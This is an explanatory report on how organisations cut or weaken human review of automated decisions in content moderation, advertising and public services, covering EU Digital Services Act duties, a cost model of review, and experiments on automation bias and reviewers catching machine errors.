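# The removal of human oversight from automated systems after deployment: content moderation, advertising and automated decisions

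## What human oversight of an automated system is and how it gets removed

Human oversight of an automated system is the ability of identified people to monitor the system, examine its decisions, and change or stop them. Online platforms, benefit agencies, insurers and employers now use software for decisions that staff used to make one by one, such as which posts stay up, who owes money back to the state, which hospital stays an insurer pays for, and which driver keeps an account. Many of these organisations at first had staff who checked the results and heard complaints. Some later cut those staff, and others kept them but took away their power to change the results.

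Removing human oversight can be an improvement. Reviewers get tired, disagree with each other and have prejudices, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that human oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases. Where the software makes fewer errors than the staff, removing the staff may help the people affected by the decisions. "Removal" therefore describes only what an organisation did, and separate evidence is needed to show whether its decisions then got worse.

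### One suspended shop

A hypothetical online marketplace runs a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort things into categories. The classifier estimates a 0.93 probability that a shop selling second-hand cameras is selling counterfeits. The system acts automatically if the estimated probability of a violation is above a set level, called the confidence threshold. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) describes hate-speech classifiers with two thresholds. The software could send a post to a human reviewer at a lower level of confidence, and would remove the post by itself only at a very high level.

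Suppose the marketplace automatically suspends shops that score 0.95 or higher and sends those scoring between 0.60 and 0.95 to a human reviewer. The camera shop goes to a reviewer. If the upper threshold were 0.90, the system would suspend the shop without human review, so whoever sets that threshold also decides how many sellers get a review.

The person who opens the case carries out a human review, which means examining a single decision before or after it takes effect. She can look at the listings, the supplier's invoices and the shop's history, and then clear the shop or suspend it. If she can't tell which to do, she needs an escalation path, a route by which a doubtful case or a warning reaches someone with the power to act on it. A trademark specialist might resolve a doubt about one odd camera. But she may also notice that the classifier flags every shop selling Soviet cameras with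 Cyrillic lettering, which a trademark specialist can't fix. Gaube and Langer's framework has separate layers for these two problems. In real-time oversight, people halt or override single outputs. In systemic oversight, they monitor results in bulk and retrain or redesign the system. A further layer, compliance oversight, is for enforcing legal and contractual duties. A reviewer who finds a risk she can't deal with reports it to another layer.

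If she suspends the shop in the European Union, the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, requires the marketplace to give the owner a statement of reasons no later than the day the suspension starts (Council of the European Union, 2022). The statement must cover the facts behind the decision, the rule at issue, any use of automated means and the ways to contest the result. The marketplace may generate this statement automatically. In *Fair Moderation Process*, the legal scholar Husovec (2024) expects larger platforms to be more likely to automate this step, and points out that the Act requires human involvement in the appeal, not in the first decision.

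An appeal is a request by the affected person to reconsider a decision. The camera seller has at least six months to lodge one, free of charge, and the platform must have qualified staff supervise the outcome. Small and micro platforms are generally exempt. If the complaint shows that the seller's conduct did not warrant the suspension, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. The seller can also go to court or to a certified outside dispute body, which normally decides within 90 days but cannot bind the platform.

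Correction then means reopening the account and releasing any money the marketplace held back. It should also include telling the people who maintain the classifier, because otherwise the same Soviet cameras may trigger it again.

If the shop was honest, its suspension was over-enforcement, which means acting against people or content that broke no rule. Under-enforcement is failing to act against people or content that did break a rule, such as a counterfeiter who keeps trading. An honest seller who loses a shop has good reason to complain, but a counterfeiter the system missed does not, so that error stays hidden until a buyer or brand owner reports it.

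### What a reviewer needs

Assigning a person to oversee a system is not enough. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is the EU authority that monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls oversight "meaningful" only if it improves the system's decisions instead of serving as a formality. The document adopts four conditions from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. The operator needs a means of overriding the system, the information to judge its output, the freedom to depart from it, and intentions that fit the job. For the camera shop, that means a working "reinstate" button, access to the invoices, no penalty for pressing the button, and a reviewer who is trying to get the answer right and not just empty the queue.

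A nominal review is one in which the reviewer has too little time, information or authority to change the result. It also makes the reviewer a convenient person to blame. Nominal reviews are hard to detect from outside. The EDPS cites an audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers accepted the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. That rate could mean that the tool is good or that the officers had stopped thinking about its recommendations, and finding out which requires looking at the cases where the tool was wrong.

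### Four forms of removal

Oversight can disappear at different points on the camera shop's path. The examples in this list are invented.

- The system acts with no person involved. The marketplace lowers its automatic threshold from 0.95 to 0.80, and cases that reviewers used to open now end in instant suspension.
- The organisation cuts its reviewers while the step stays on paper. Forty reviewers become four, and the terms of service still promise that a person checks each case.
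- The reviewers keep the step but lose time, information or authority. They can no longer open the invoices, or they need a manager's signature to clear a shop.
- The organisation closes or automates the complaint channel. The appeal form now feeds a program that sends every seller the same refusal.

These forms overlap. If 8,000 flagged shops arrive each day, forty reviewers working eight hours have nearly two and a half minutes for each. Four reviewers have about 14 seconds. Forty reviewers would have the same 14 seconds if a manager multiplied their quota by ten and they met it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched welfare recipients' reported income against tax records between 2016 and 2019, falls somewhere between these forms. Staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but according to the EDPS, many passed them on without proper review, under targets that put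 volume ahead of accuracy.

Polish employment offices are a clearer case of lost authority. Between 2014 and 2019, they used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Client advisers had the formal power to override the category, but they had excessive workloads and little guidance on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above, even though the written rule still allowed them.

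Husovec recalls that some platforms used to limit their moderation workload by capping the number of reports of illegal content they accepted from one internet address or account, or by making reports burdensome to submit. This probably led to under-enforcement, whereas blocking a suspended seller's appeal leaves a wrongful suspension in place.

Outsiders can detect some of these changes more easily than others. Anyone can see that a complaint form has closed, and a lower threshold may show up as a jump in automatic suspensions. Fourteen-second reviews leave no public trace and usually become known only through a court file, an inquiry, a leak or an employee willing to talk.

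Two other situations are easily confused with removal. In one, the oversight never existed. When the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group never had the power to alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Students were harmed, but no oversight power had been removed from the group. The difference matters for evidence because only a removal allows a comparison of the system before and after it lost a safeguard.

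The other is a change in the rules. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, relaxed its policies on hate speech and misinformation. It also announced that its filters would need much higher confidence before taking content down, and that it would wait for a user's report before acting on less severe violations. Kayyali notes that public reaction concentrated on the policies and the end of Meta's American fact-checking programme, although the change in automation was also significant. If a post still breaks the rules but the platform no longer acts on it, the change is in enforcement rather than in the rules. A count of total removals combines the effects of both. Raising the confidence threshold also does not remove human oversight, because it takes decisions away from the software. It should reduce over-enforcement but let more violations through.

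### Who has to answer for a wrong decision

Accountability for an automated decision consists of three duties: to explain the decision, to correct it if it was wrong, and to pay for the harm. An accountability gap exists when harm occurs and no person or body has to do any of these. It is useful to separate the duties because organisations often meet one and neglect another. For example, a marketplace that reopens the camera shop after three weeks, but gives no explanation or compensation, has met only the duty to correct its error.

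Platforms fail even at explaining their decisions, which looks like the easiest of their duties. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the federal agency that coordinates enforcement of the Digital Services Act there, received more than 2,000 complaints of possible infringements in 2025. Most concerned reporting systems that were hard to use, or inadequate reasons for restricting accounts or for restricting, removing or keeping content. In July 2026 the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) told the marketplace eBay that it had infringed several provisions of the Act and gave it a chance to respond before any final decision. The trade newsletter writer Drecksler (2026) reports in *German regulator finds eBay violated the EU's Digital Services Act* that the failings included insufficient explanations when eBay removed listings or suspended accounts. In March 2026 the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) reported that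 business users often find single products missing from a platform with no statement of reasons, though a separate EU regulation on platforms and their business customers requires one.

Bearing the cost of an error is the duty most likely to stay with the person who suffered it. Suppose the camera shop loses €9,000 in sales while it is closed, and an outside dispute body sides with the owner. Under the Council of the European Union text, the marketplace must pay the body's fees and the owner's reasonable expenses in the dispute. The lost sales are not an expense of the dispute, so the owner would have to seek that money elsewhere, for instance in court. Because the body's decision is not binding, the marketplace could also pay the fees and expenses but keep the shop closed.

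### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

The figure most often available to platforms and regulators is the overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that the organisation reverses. It can differ greatly from the share of all decisions that were wrong. In an invented example, two marketplaces each suspend 1,000 shops in a month.

Marketplace A has a visible appeal button and gives its staff time to review each case. It has wrongly suspended 100 honest shops. Forty of them appeal, along with 60 counterfeiters, and the staff reinstate 30 of the honest shops. Marketplace B has wrongly suspended 300 honest shops. Its appeal form is hard to find, and its staff have seconds to review each case. It receives 50 appeals, 40 of them from honest shops, and reinstates five shops.

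| | Marketplace A | Marketplace B |
|---|---|---|
| Shops suspended | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Honest shops among them | 100 | 300 |
| Appeals | 100 | 50 |
| Shops reinstated | 30 | 5 |
| Overturn rate | 30% | 10% |
| Share of suspensions that were wrong | 10% | 30% |

B makes three times as many wrong suspensions as A but reports an overturn rate only a third as high. If A became like B by cutting its appeals staff and making the appeal form hard to find, its published overturn rate would fall from 30% to 10%, and a hurried reader would mistake the drop for an improvement.

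The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million of their own decisions in two years. Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, reports that users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems and that the platforms overturned about 30% of them. These reversals corrected many mistakes, but they don't show how often platforms err, because people who contest a decision are not a random sample of those who received one.

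Even the bottom row of the table omits the counterfeiters whom nobody suspended. Suppose marketplace A hosts 100,000 shops, of which 1,500 sell counterfeits. It catches 900 of them, misses 600, and suspends 100 honest shops by mistake. Its accuracy (the share of all classifications that are correct) is 99.3%, its precision (the share of suspensions that are correct) is 90%, and its recall (the share of counterfeiters it catches) is 60%. Kayyali warns that a platform that tells a lawmaker its classifier is "99% accurate" could mean any of these measures.

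The Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the number of reversals separately from the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. To estimate a true error rate, an organisation has to draw a random sample from all its decisions, including decisions to do nothing, and have competent people judge them afresh. The EDPS notes that sampling usually finds an error after the harm has happened, and that it can miss a group the system treats badly unless someone designs the sample to include that group. Sampling also doesn't help a shop that falls outside the sample, so the owner still needs an appeal that a person will read.

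## Why organisations cut human review after deployment

An organisation pays its reviewers every month but sees much less of the harm they prevent, because most of it would have fallen on other people. A simple cost model shows how an organisation can save money by cutting reviewers even when the harm they prevent far outweighs their cost.

### A cost model of review

Let c be the cost of reviewing one case, e the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, d the share of those errors that a reviewer catches, and L the harm one error does, in money. Reviewing a case prevents e × d × L of harm on average, so review is worth its cost to everyone together if

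c < e × d × L

The operator, meaning the organisation that runs the system, bears only a share s of the harm, for example through refunds, lawsuits and lost customers. The affected person or the public bears the rest. Review therefore pays for the operator only if

c < e × d × s × L

Suppose a human review costs the operator $2 and the machine errs in 5% of cases. Suppose also that reviewers catch 60% of the errors, and that each error does $500 of harm, 10% of it to the operator. Each review then prevents an average of $15 of harm, including $1.50 to the operator. The net benefit to everyone combined is $13 per review, but the operator loses 50 cents. Over a million cases a year, cutting the reviewers saves the operator $500,000 and costs other people $13.5 million.

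The operator would keep the reviewers if it bore more than 13.3% of the harm ($2 ÷ $15). Outsiders rarely know what share an operator bears. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclosed in US securities filings. If a filing left out the relevant risk, the study could not show whether the incident had cost the company nothing or the company had not disclosed the cost. The share can even be negative, because a platform that misses a fraudulent advertiser keeps collecting the advertiser's money. Meta limited how much revenue its enforcement against advertisers could cost.

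The model may also explain why operators often cut review some time after launch. At first nobody knows the error rate, so review helps to measure it, and reviewers' decisions can also serve as training data. Both benefits shrink as the system matures, but each review still takes a person's time. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a theory of the whole economy on the difference between the cost of automating a task, which keeps falling, and the cost of checking it, which can fall only so far because checking takes human time. They conclude that deploying unverified systems becomes "privately rational" even though the risk falls on others. Their prediction is theoretical, and they did not measure what happened at companies that cut their reviewers.

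### When removal is right for everyone

Changing one number at a time in the example shows where review stops being worth its cost to everyone together.

| Number | In the example | Removal is right for everyone if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a review (c) | $2 | above $15 |
| Machine's error rate (e) | 5% | below 0.67% |
| Share of errors caught (d) | 60% | below 8% |
| Harm per error (L) | $500 | below about $67 |

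The operator's share of the harm isn't in the table because it only changes who pays.

The example so far assumes that reviewers only correct mistakes, but real reviewers also overturn correct decisions. Suppose they overturn 1% of the correct decisions, and each reversal does $500 of harm. In the original example, review still prevents $10.25 of harm per case ($15 minus $4.75). If the machine's error rate falls to 1%, review prevents $3 of harm per case but causes $4.95, so it does net harm even if it costs nothing. Experiments lend this some support. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI systems together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination did worse where the AI was better than the people, and did better where it wasn't.

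An operator can also remove review from some cases and keep it for others. Suppose a tenth of cases are doubtful, and the machine errs in 45.5% of those and 0.5% of the rest, so its overall error rate is still 5%. Reviewing a doubtful case prevents $136.50 of harm on average. The operator would bear $13.65 of that, so it would pay $2 for the review even if it considered only its own losses. Reviewing one of the other cases prevents $1.50 of harm on average, which is less than the review costs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a similar division, in which people approve individual decisions only when they exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable groups.

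A company can let software decide the clear cases and have staff review only the doubtful ones, which could be a tenth of the total. This weakens the argument in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* (Clyde, 2021) that a company with enough staff to review decisions faithfully would have no need to automate them. But the division works only if the software can identify the doubtful cases. A classifier that gives every seller of Soviet cameras a score of 0.97 treats them all as clear cases and sends none to a reviewer.

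A second program might check the first more cheaply than human reviewers can. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, found that AI models asked to work up a lung nodule often left out other life-threatening findings that they could report when asked an open question. In a test of 24 scenarios, a separate AI check with open-ended instructions restored every omitted finding. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI systems checking each other can share blind spots, and 24 scenarios are too few to rule that out.

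### How automation makes its own overseers worse

The share of errors that reviewers catch depends partly on what the automation leaves them to do. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers who consider workers unreliable automate everything they can, which leaves workers to do the remaining tasks, watch the machine and take over when it fails.

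Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skills fade without use. A worker who has only monitored for years may no longer be able to run the process by hand, and is asked to do so just when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge also cites research showing that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if managers bought the computer because it can take more information into account than a person can, a person checking its decisions as it makes them has what Bainbridge calls "an impossible task".

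The first people to monitor an automated plant rely on their experience of running it by hand, which their successors never get. Catalini and colleagues expect the same in office work, where automating entry-level jobs deprives future checkers of the training those jobs provided.

Suppose that over several years the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 60% to 6%. A $2 review then prevents only $1.50 of harm, and an operator that tests its reviewers will correctly find that they aren't worth the money. But the operator's own system caused the decline, and the operator could have paid to keep the reviewers skilled. Bainbridge suggested letting workers control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. A marketplace could have reviewers judge some shops before they see the classifier's score. People may need more training as a system becomes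 more reliable, because they get less practice.

Many operators don't know how often their reviewers catch errors. *READY or Not* (2026), a proposal for testing AI agents before companies rely on them, treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or at least state openly as an assumption.

Bainbridge's argument fits some kinds of oversight better than others. Someone watching a dashboard of automatic decisions is in much the same position as a control-room worker, but a content moderator who opens one flagged post after another gets plenty of practice and is more likely to suffer from haste than from boredom. A catch rate can also leave out part of what people contribute. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a later commentary on Bainbridge, argues that the variability of human performance is an asset as well as a liability. An example would be the reviewer who departed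 from her checklist and noticed the Cyrillic lettering.

### What an operator gains from a powerless reviewer

Under the cost model, an operator has no reason to pay for reviewers who catch almost nothing. Some operators keep a nominal review anyway, and two theories help explain why.

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses "quasi-automation" for systems that make the decisions but include a person to rubber-stamp them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions with legal or similarly significant effects if they are based solely on automated processing. An operator can try to avoid these rules by putting a person at the end of the process, even one who never changes anything. Openly removing that reviewer could therefore give the people affected by the decisions more rights.

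In one of Wagner's examples, border police search passengers whom an algorithm has picked out using airline booking data and social media. EU border guards have an average of 12 seconds to judge each traveller. Officers can in theory ignore the algorithm's leads, but Wagner thinks they are very unlikely to, partly because the police use the searches to test the algorithm. The officers, unlike the software's developers, are personally liable for mistakes. At Facebook, software decided which user complaints reached a moderator, who had a few seconds for each, and another algorithm checked the moderator's answers for consistency. Wagner suspects from how the work was organised that Facebook employed moderators partly to give the impression that humans were in charge, but accepts that they may also have done things that software could not yet do.

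Wagner lists seven signs of quasi-automation: the reviewer has little time, weak qualifications, heavy personal liability, poor support, work arranged around the machine, too little information, or no authority that she regularly uses. The last sign is as ambiguous as the Spanish police's 95% acceptance rate with Viogén. The legal loophole is also narrower than it looks, because European data protection authorities have said that human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. But to enforce that, they have to find out what happens during the review.

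The other theory, from Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), is that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it takes the blame for something they had little control over, and the technology keeps its reputation. Elish compares that person to the part of a car built to crumple in a crash.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. They had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and inferring it from another tank misled them. Managers had also ignored a recurring problem with clogged filters. Early news coverage still blamed the accident mainly on human error. Elish finds a similar pattern after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that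 the car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that its automatic braking had been disabled.

People don't always blame the nearest operator when an automated system fails. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and investigators had months to trace it to the software before the accidents became widely known. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones, in which an operator takes the blame for a system's failure, mostly in the immediate aftermath of highly publicised accidents. She also notes that automation has made flying much safer overall, so automation can reduce accidents even if the wrong people are blamed for those that still happen.

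*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026) reports that when a person and an AI system share responsibility for a bad outcome, observers in experiments also shift it towards the person. This is surprising because earlier research had found that people readily blame algorithms. Lawsuits may also shift responsibility towards individual workers. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) observes that the nearest worker is often the easiest person to sue but not the most culpable. The effect is probably stronger for a nurse or a driver than for a content moderator, whose name the user almost never learns.

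In the cost model, an operator can save money by shifting blame onto a reviewer. Suppose that having a reviewer lowers the operator's share of the harm from 10% to 6%. Without a reviewer, errors cost the operator $2.50 per case. With a careful $2 review, the operator pays $2.60 in total, including its share of the harm from errors the reviewer misses. With a ten-cent glance that catches no errors, the total is $1.60. The operator therefore pays least when it keeps the reviewer but gives her too little time to catch errors.

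### Can a rule requiring human oversight do harm?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies and argues that they can make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems.

The argument assumes that people can't reliably do the checking these policies require. Laboratory experiments have tested this, and everyday workloads make it plausible. Green told the Financial Times that people overseeing decisions such as Gmail account bans have many cases and a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). Defenders of oversight reply that people fail under bad conditions, which organisations can improve. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) addresses the criticism that oversight only legitimises imperfect systems, and examines when oversight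 is effective. Gaube and colleagues count oversight as effective only if it reduces harm, and treat it as one layer of protection among several. The defenders' reply is a good answer to the claim that people can never oversee algorithms, but a much weaker defence of a policy that requires a reviewer without ensuring that the conditions for effective oversight are met.

Green infers too quickly that a policy relying on unreliable reviewers leaves the public unprotected. In the original example, a reviewer who catches only 10% of errors still prevents $2.50 of harm at a cost of $2.

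But Green also holds that oversight policies affect which systems governments adopt. Officials may accept an algorithm they would otherwise have rejected, because a person will check it. Suppose an agency replaces staff who err in 3% of cases with software that errs in 5%, and reviewers catch a tenth of the software's errors. The error rate rises from 3% to 4.5%, and the promise of review helped to justify the change. A weak reviewer is better than none once the system is running, but the public would have been better off without the system. Much of the dispute is about how often this happens, which is hard to find out because an agency short of money might have bought the software anyway. The point also applies less to private companies, which usually don't need an oversight policy to justify using a spam filter.

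The last step in the argument is that vendors and agencies use the reviewer as a "moral crumple zone" to escape responsibility. But this may be a fault in the liability rules, and a law could hold the agency responsible whether or not an employee approved the decision. Green's remedy also puts the burden on institutions. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works, then get democratic approval before adopting the system. Green accepts leaving decisions mostly to an algorithm where it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. However, unless the agency had to seek approval again for later cuts, it could win approval with forty reviewers and then reduce them to four.

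Wilson and colleagues extend Green's worry from policies to marketing. They call it "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, when a company or writer uses the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe without explaining what the human does. The phrase suits a remote-controlled robot, which sends information to a person and receives instructions back, but a system that decides on loans or benefits usually has no such loop. They propose asking what effect the human has on the decisions and what the evidence for it is. If no effect is evident, they say, it is probably humanwashing. This is a useful question to ask a company, but one with good reviewers may still fail the test if it publishes nothing about them.

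### Is there a pattern?

Clyde predicts that technology companies will reduce reviewers' power "to a minimum whenever possible". The full claim is that organisations launch automated systems with human oversight and later cut it because they save the cost and bear little of the harm, which makes their decisions worse for the people affected. The cost model shows that organisations can have a motive to do this, but not how often they do it or how often decisions get worse as a result.

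Documented cases can't easily show how often cutting human review does serious harm, because most of them became known through failure. A company that replaces its reviewers with better software gives journalists and courts little to investigate. Suppose 1,000 organisations cut human review, 100 of them do serious harm, and the public learns of 40 harmful cuts and nine harmless ones. Failures then make up 82% of the known cases but only 10% of all cases. Someone who knew only those 49 cases and the total of 1,000 could conclude only that between 4% and 99% of the cuts did serious harm.

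Public databases of AI incidents have this problem too. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that the AI Incident Database relies on media reports, which favour surprising or controversial events, and that contributors submit only a very small fraction of the incidents the media cover. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, add that a raw count combines how readily people report incidents, how widely they use AI, and how often each use does harm. A rising count may only mean that more people use the systems.

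The missing cases include failures as well as successes. Mengesha and colleagues find that news-based databases over-represent dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow, diffuse harm. If ten thousand sellers each lose a week's income, the loss may never be reported in the news. The record therefore exaggerates the share of removals that fail and misses many failures.

A well-documented case can still show that a particular organisation cut its reviewers, why it did so and what happened to the people affected. To learn how common such outcomes are, researchers need the operators' own records of all decisions, including the errors that someone caught in time. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) calls a partnership with the operators the most direct way to get these records. Even complete records would not by themselves show that cutting review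 caused more errors, because companies choose when to cut. A company that dismisses its reviewers may also be short of money and neglecting its software, and that neglect would add to its errors. If errors were three times as common at companies that cut review, then by a standard formula in that paper, a hidden factor such as financial trouble could explain the whole difference only if it made both a cut and an error at least 5.4 times as likely.

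## Experiments on whether people catch a machine's errors

In an experiment, researchers rather than the company decide who works with or without the software, and they often know which of its recommendations are wrong. They can therefore measure the share of errors that reviewers catch, which was assumed to be 60% in the cost model.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, so reviewers catch too few errors. It leads to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the software didn't flag it, and commission errors, in which they follow a wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to disregard software, even good software, often after seeing it make a mistake. It leads reviewers to overturn too many correct decisions.

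### Missed alarms and false alarms

Much of the early research came from aviation. In *Automation*, Skitka describes an experiment, published in 1999, in which 80 students flew simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and had to respond to each of 100 events by pressing the right button. Half of them had an aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. It handled 88 events correctly, missed six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The researchers had told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right.

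Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although they had perfect evidence on the same screen. Students who felt that the aid took over some of their responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

Even so, the aid helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.7 for students without it. They gained about 11 correct responses where the aid was right and lost about six where it was wrong. At those rates, an aid would have to fail at about 20% of events before it did as much harm as good. Automation bias alone therefore doesn't show that people would be better off without the software.

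Professionals make these errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Almost all the pilots shut down an engine, yet in a later questionnaire they said that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, found that airline pilots often "remembered" confirming signs that had not been there. So an organisation can't find out whether its reviewers check the software's work just by asking them. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggestion was wrong.

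Skitka also tested simple remedies on another 144 students. Adding a second person to help monitor the screen made no measurable difference, and neither did telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions or printing "Verify" beside each one. Explaining the two kinds of error to students reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but not the number of unannounced events they missed. Among the airline pilots, those who felt accountable for their performance double-checked more and made fewer errors. But when Mosier and colleagues tried to make pilots accountable, performance did not change significantly, so the pilots who felt accountable may just have been more careful people.

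### Can reviewers tell good recommendations from bad ones?

Some of the best experimental evidence for removing reviewers comes from a test of risk scores like those American judges use. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 online workers to estimate how likely real defendants were to miss court or be rearrested if released before trial. Each worker judged 25 defendants, and some workers also saw a risk score. The researchers knew what the defendants had gone on to do, so they could count false positives, meaning people who were predicted to violate the terms of release but did not.

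| Who made the prediction | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| People without the score | 17.7% |
| People with the score | 14.8% |
| The score alone | 10.1% |

The score made people more accurate, but they still did worse than the score alone, which fits the survey by Vaccaro and colleagues. People using the score could not tell how accurate it was on the cases they had seen, and those who were more confident in their own predictions tended to do worse. They also introduced a racial bias of their own. When the score was higher than what people estimated without it, it shifted predictions for black defendants about 26% more than for white defendants.

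However, the experiment gave people little chance to improve on the software's score. The profiles contained the five facts that the software used, plus the defendant's race and gender. A judge may also hear from the defendant's lawyer, and has more experience than the online workers, who typically spent 12 minutes on the whole task. The experiment is good evidence that people add little when they have little more information than the software, but much weaker evidence about reviewers who can open a case file.

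In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues described the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. One group decided alone. Another had advice from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality. A third had advice from a system that used both and favoured men and Germans, and the researchers warned this group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

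Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. People deciding alone somewhat favoured women. With the fair system, that bias disappeared, and with the discriminatory system it turned into a bias against women. The fair system did not reduce bias by nationality.

EU Policy Lab (2025) took the result to show that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. That is correct, but the cause was not blind obedience. Even when a system graded one applicant well above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, close to chance. Because they gave both systems a little weight, they did not block the bad advice or get the full benefit of the good advice.

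The payments also gave participants little reason to resist discrimination. Their earnings depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed, and most would have earned more by always following either system. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. An employer that profits from a biased system can't rely on its staff to correct it.

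Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better at catching errors. They answer a hotline and decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. From August 2016 they saw a risk score from 1 to 20 for most cases. A "mandatory" label marked the most serious cases, and staff could decline to investigate those only with a supervisor's approval. A fault in the tool gave it wrong inputs, which made some scores too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done, using data on 11,802 referrals.

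Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others, so they were not simply following the score. Social workers then offered services in more than half of the investigated cases whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in that range.

Staff were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. Below the highest scores, they treated inflated and correct scores almost alike. Perhaps they preferred an unnecessary visit to leaving a child in danger, and for mandatory cases they also had to persuade a supervisor before skipping one.

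This study comes closest to showing what a county would lose by letting a faulty tool decide alone. It is less controlled than a laboratory experiment, because De-Arteaga and colleagues could not assign wrong scores at random. Most of the errors were also small, and a recalculated score is still only an estimate of risk. But the staff were making real decisions about children, and no one had planned the fault as a test.

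### Checking adverts and posts with AI suggestions

Some recent experiments study work closer to content moderation. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026) studied reviewers at their own company, Anoki, which generates 15-second video adverts from shops' product pages. AI programs flag possible defects, such as an extra pocket on a pair of trousers, and a reviewer accepts or rejects each finding. Five reviewers checked 120 adverts this way. Two reviewers then checked 60 of them without seeing the AI findings.

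Reviewers who saw the findings marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes, compared with 26% for those who didn't. One person reviewed the same adverts twice, two weeks apart, and marked the product as wrong in 57% of scenes when they saw the findings and 19% when they didn't.

Either the software pointed out real defects that people overlook, or it led reviewers to report defects that weren't there. Reviewers accepted 75% of its findings about products. In a separate test against labels made by people who hadn't seen the software's output, only 46% of its product findings were right. If the same share had been right for the 120 adverts, reviewers would have accepted at least 29 wrong findings in every 100. But those adverts probably had more defects than the test scenes, which would make more of the findings right, and Agarwaal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of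 the agreement was over-trust.

The reviewers rejected 153 of the software's 187 findings about mispronounced words, so they were not just clicking "accept". They probably rejected so many because anyone can hear whether a word sounds right, whereas checking a pocket means comparing a moving picture with several photographs. They also found problems that the software missed. In 60 of the 88 reviews where a reviewer reported a problem with the script, the software had found nothing wrong with it. The company would have lost those 60 reports if it had asked people to check only the scripts that the software flagged.

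Without AI findings, the person who reviewed the adverts both ways marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 adverts but only 12% in the last 20, while the typical review time fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With the findings on screen, the same person's marking stayed fairly steady. One reviewer tiring is weak evidence, but it suggests that software-assisted reviewers should be compared with people as they actually work, including when they lose concentration.

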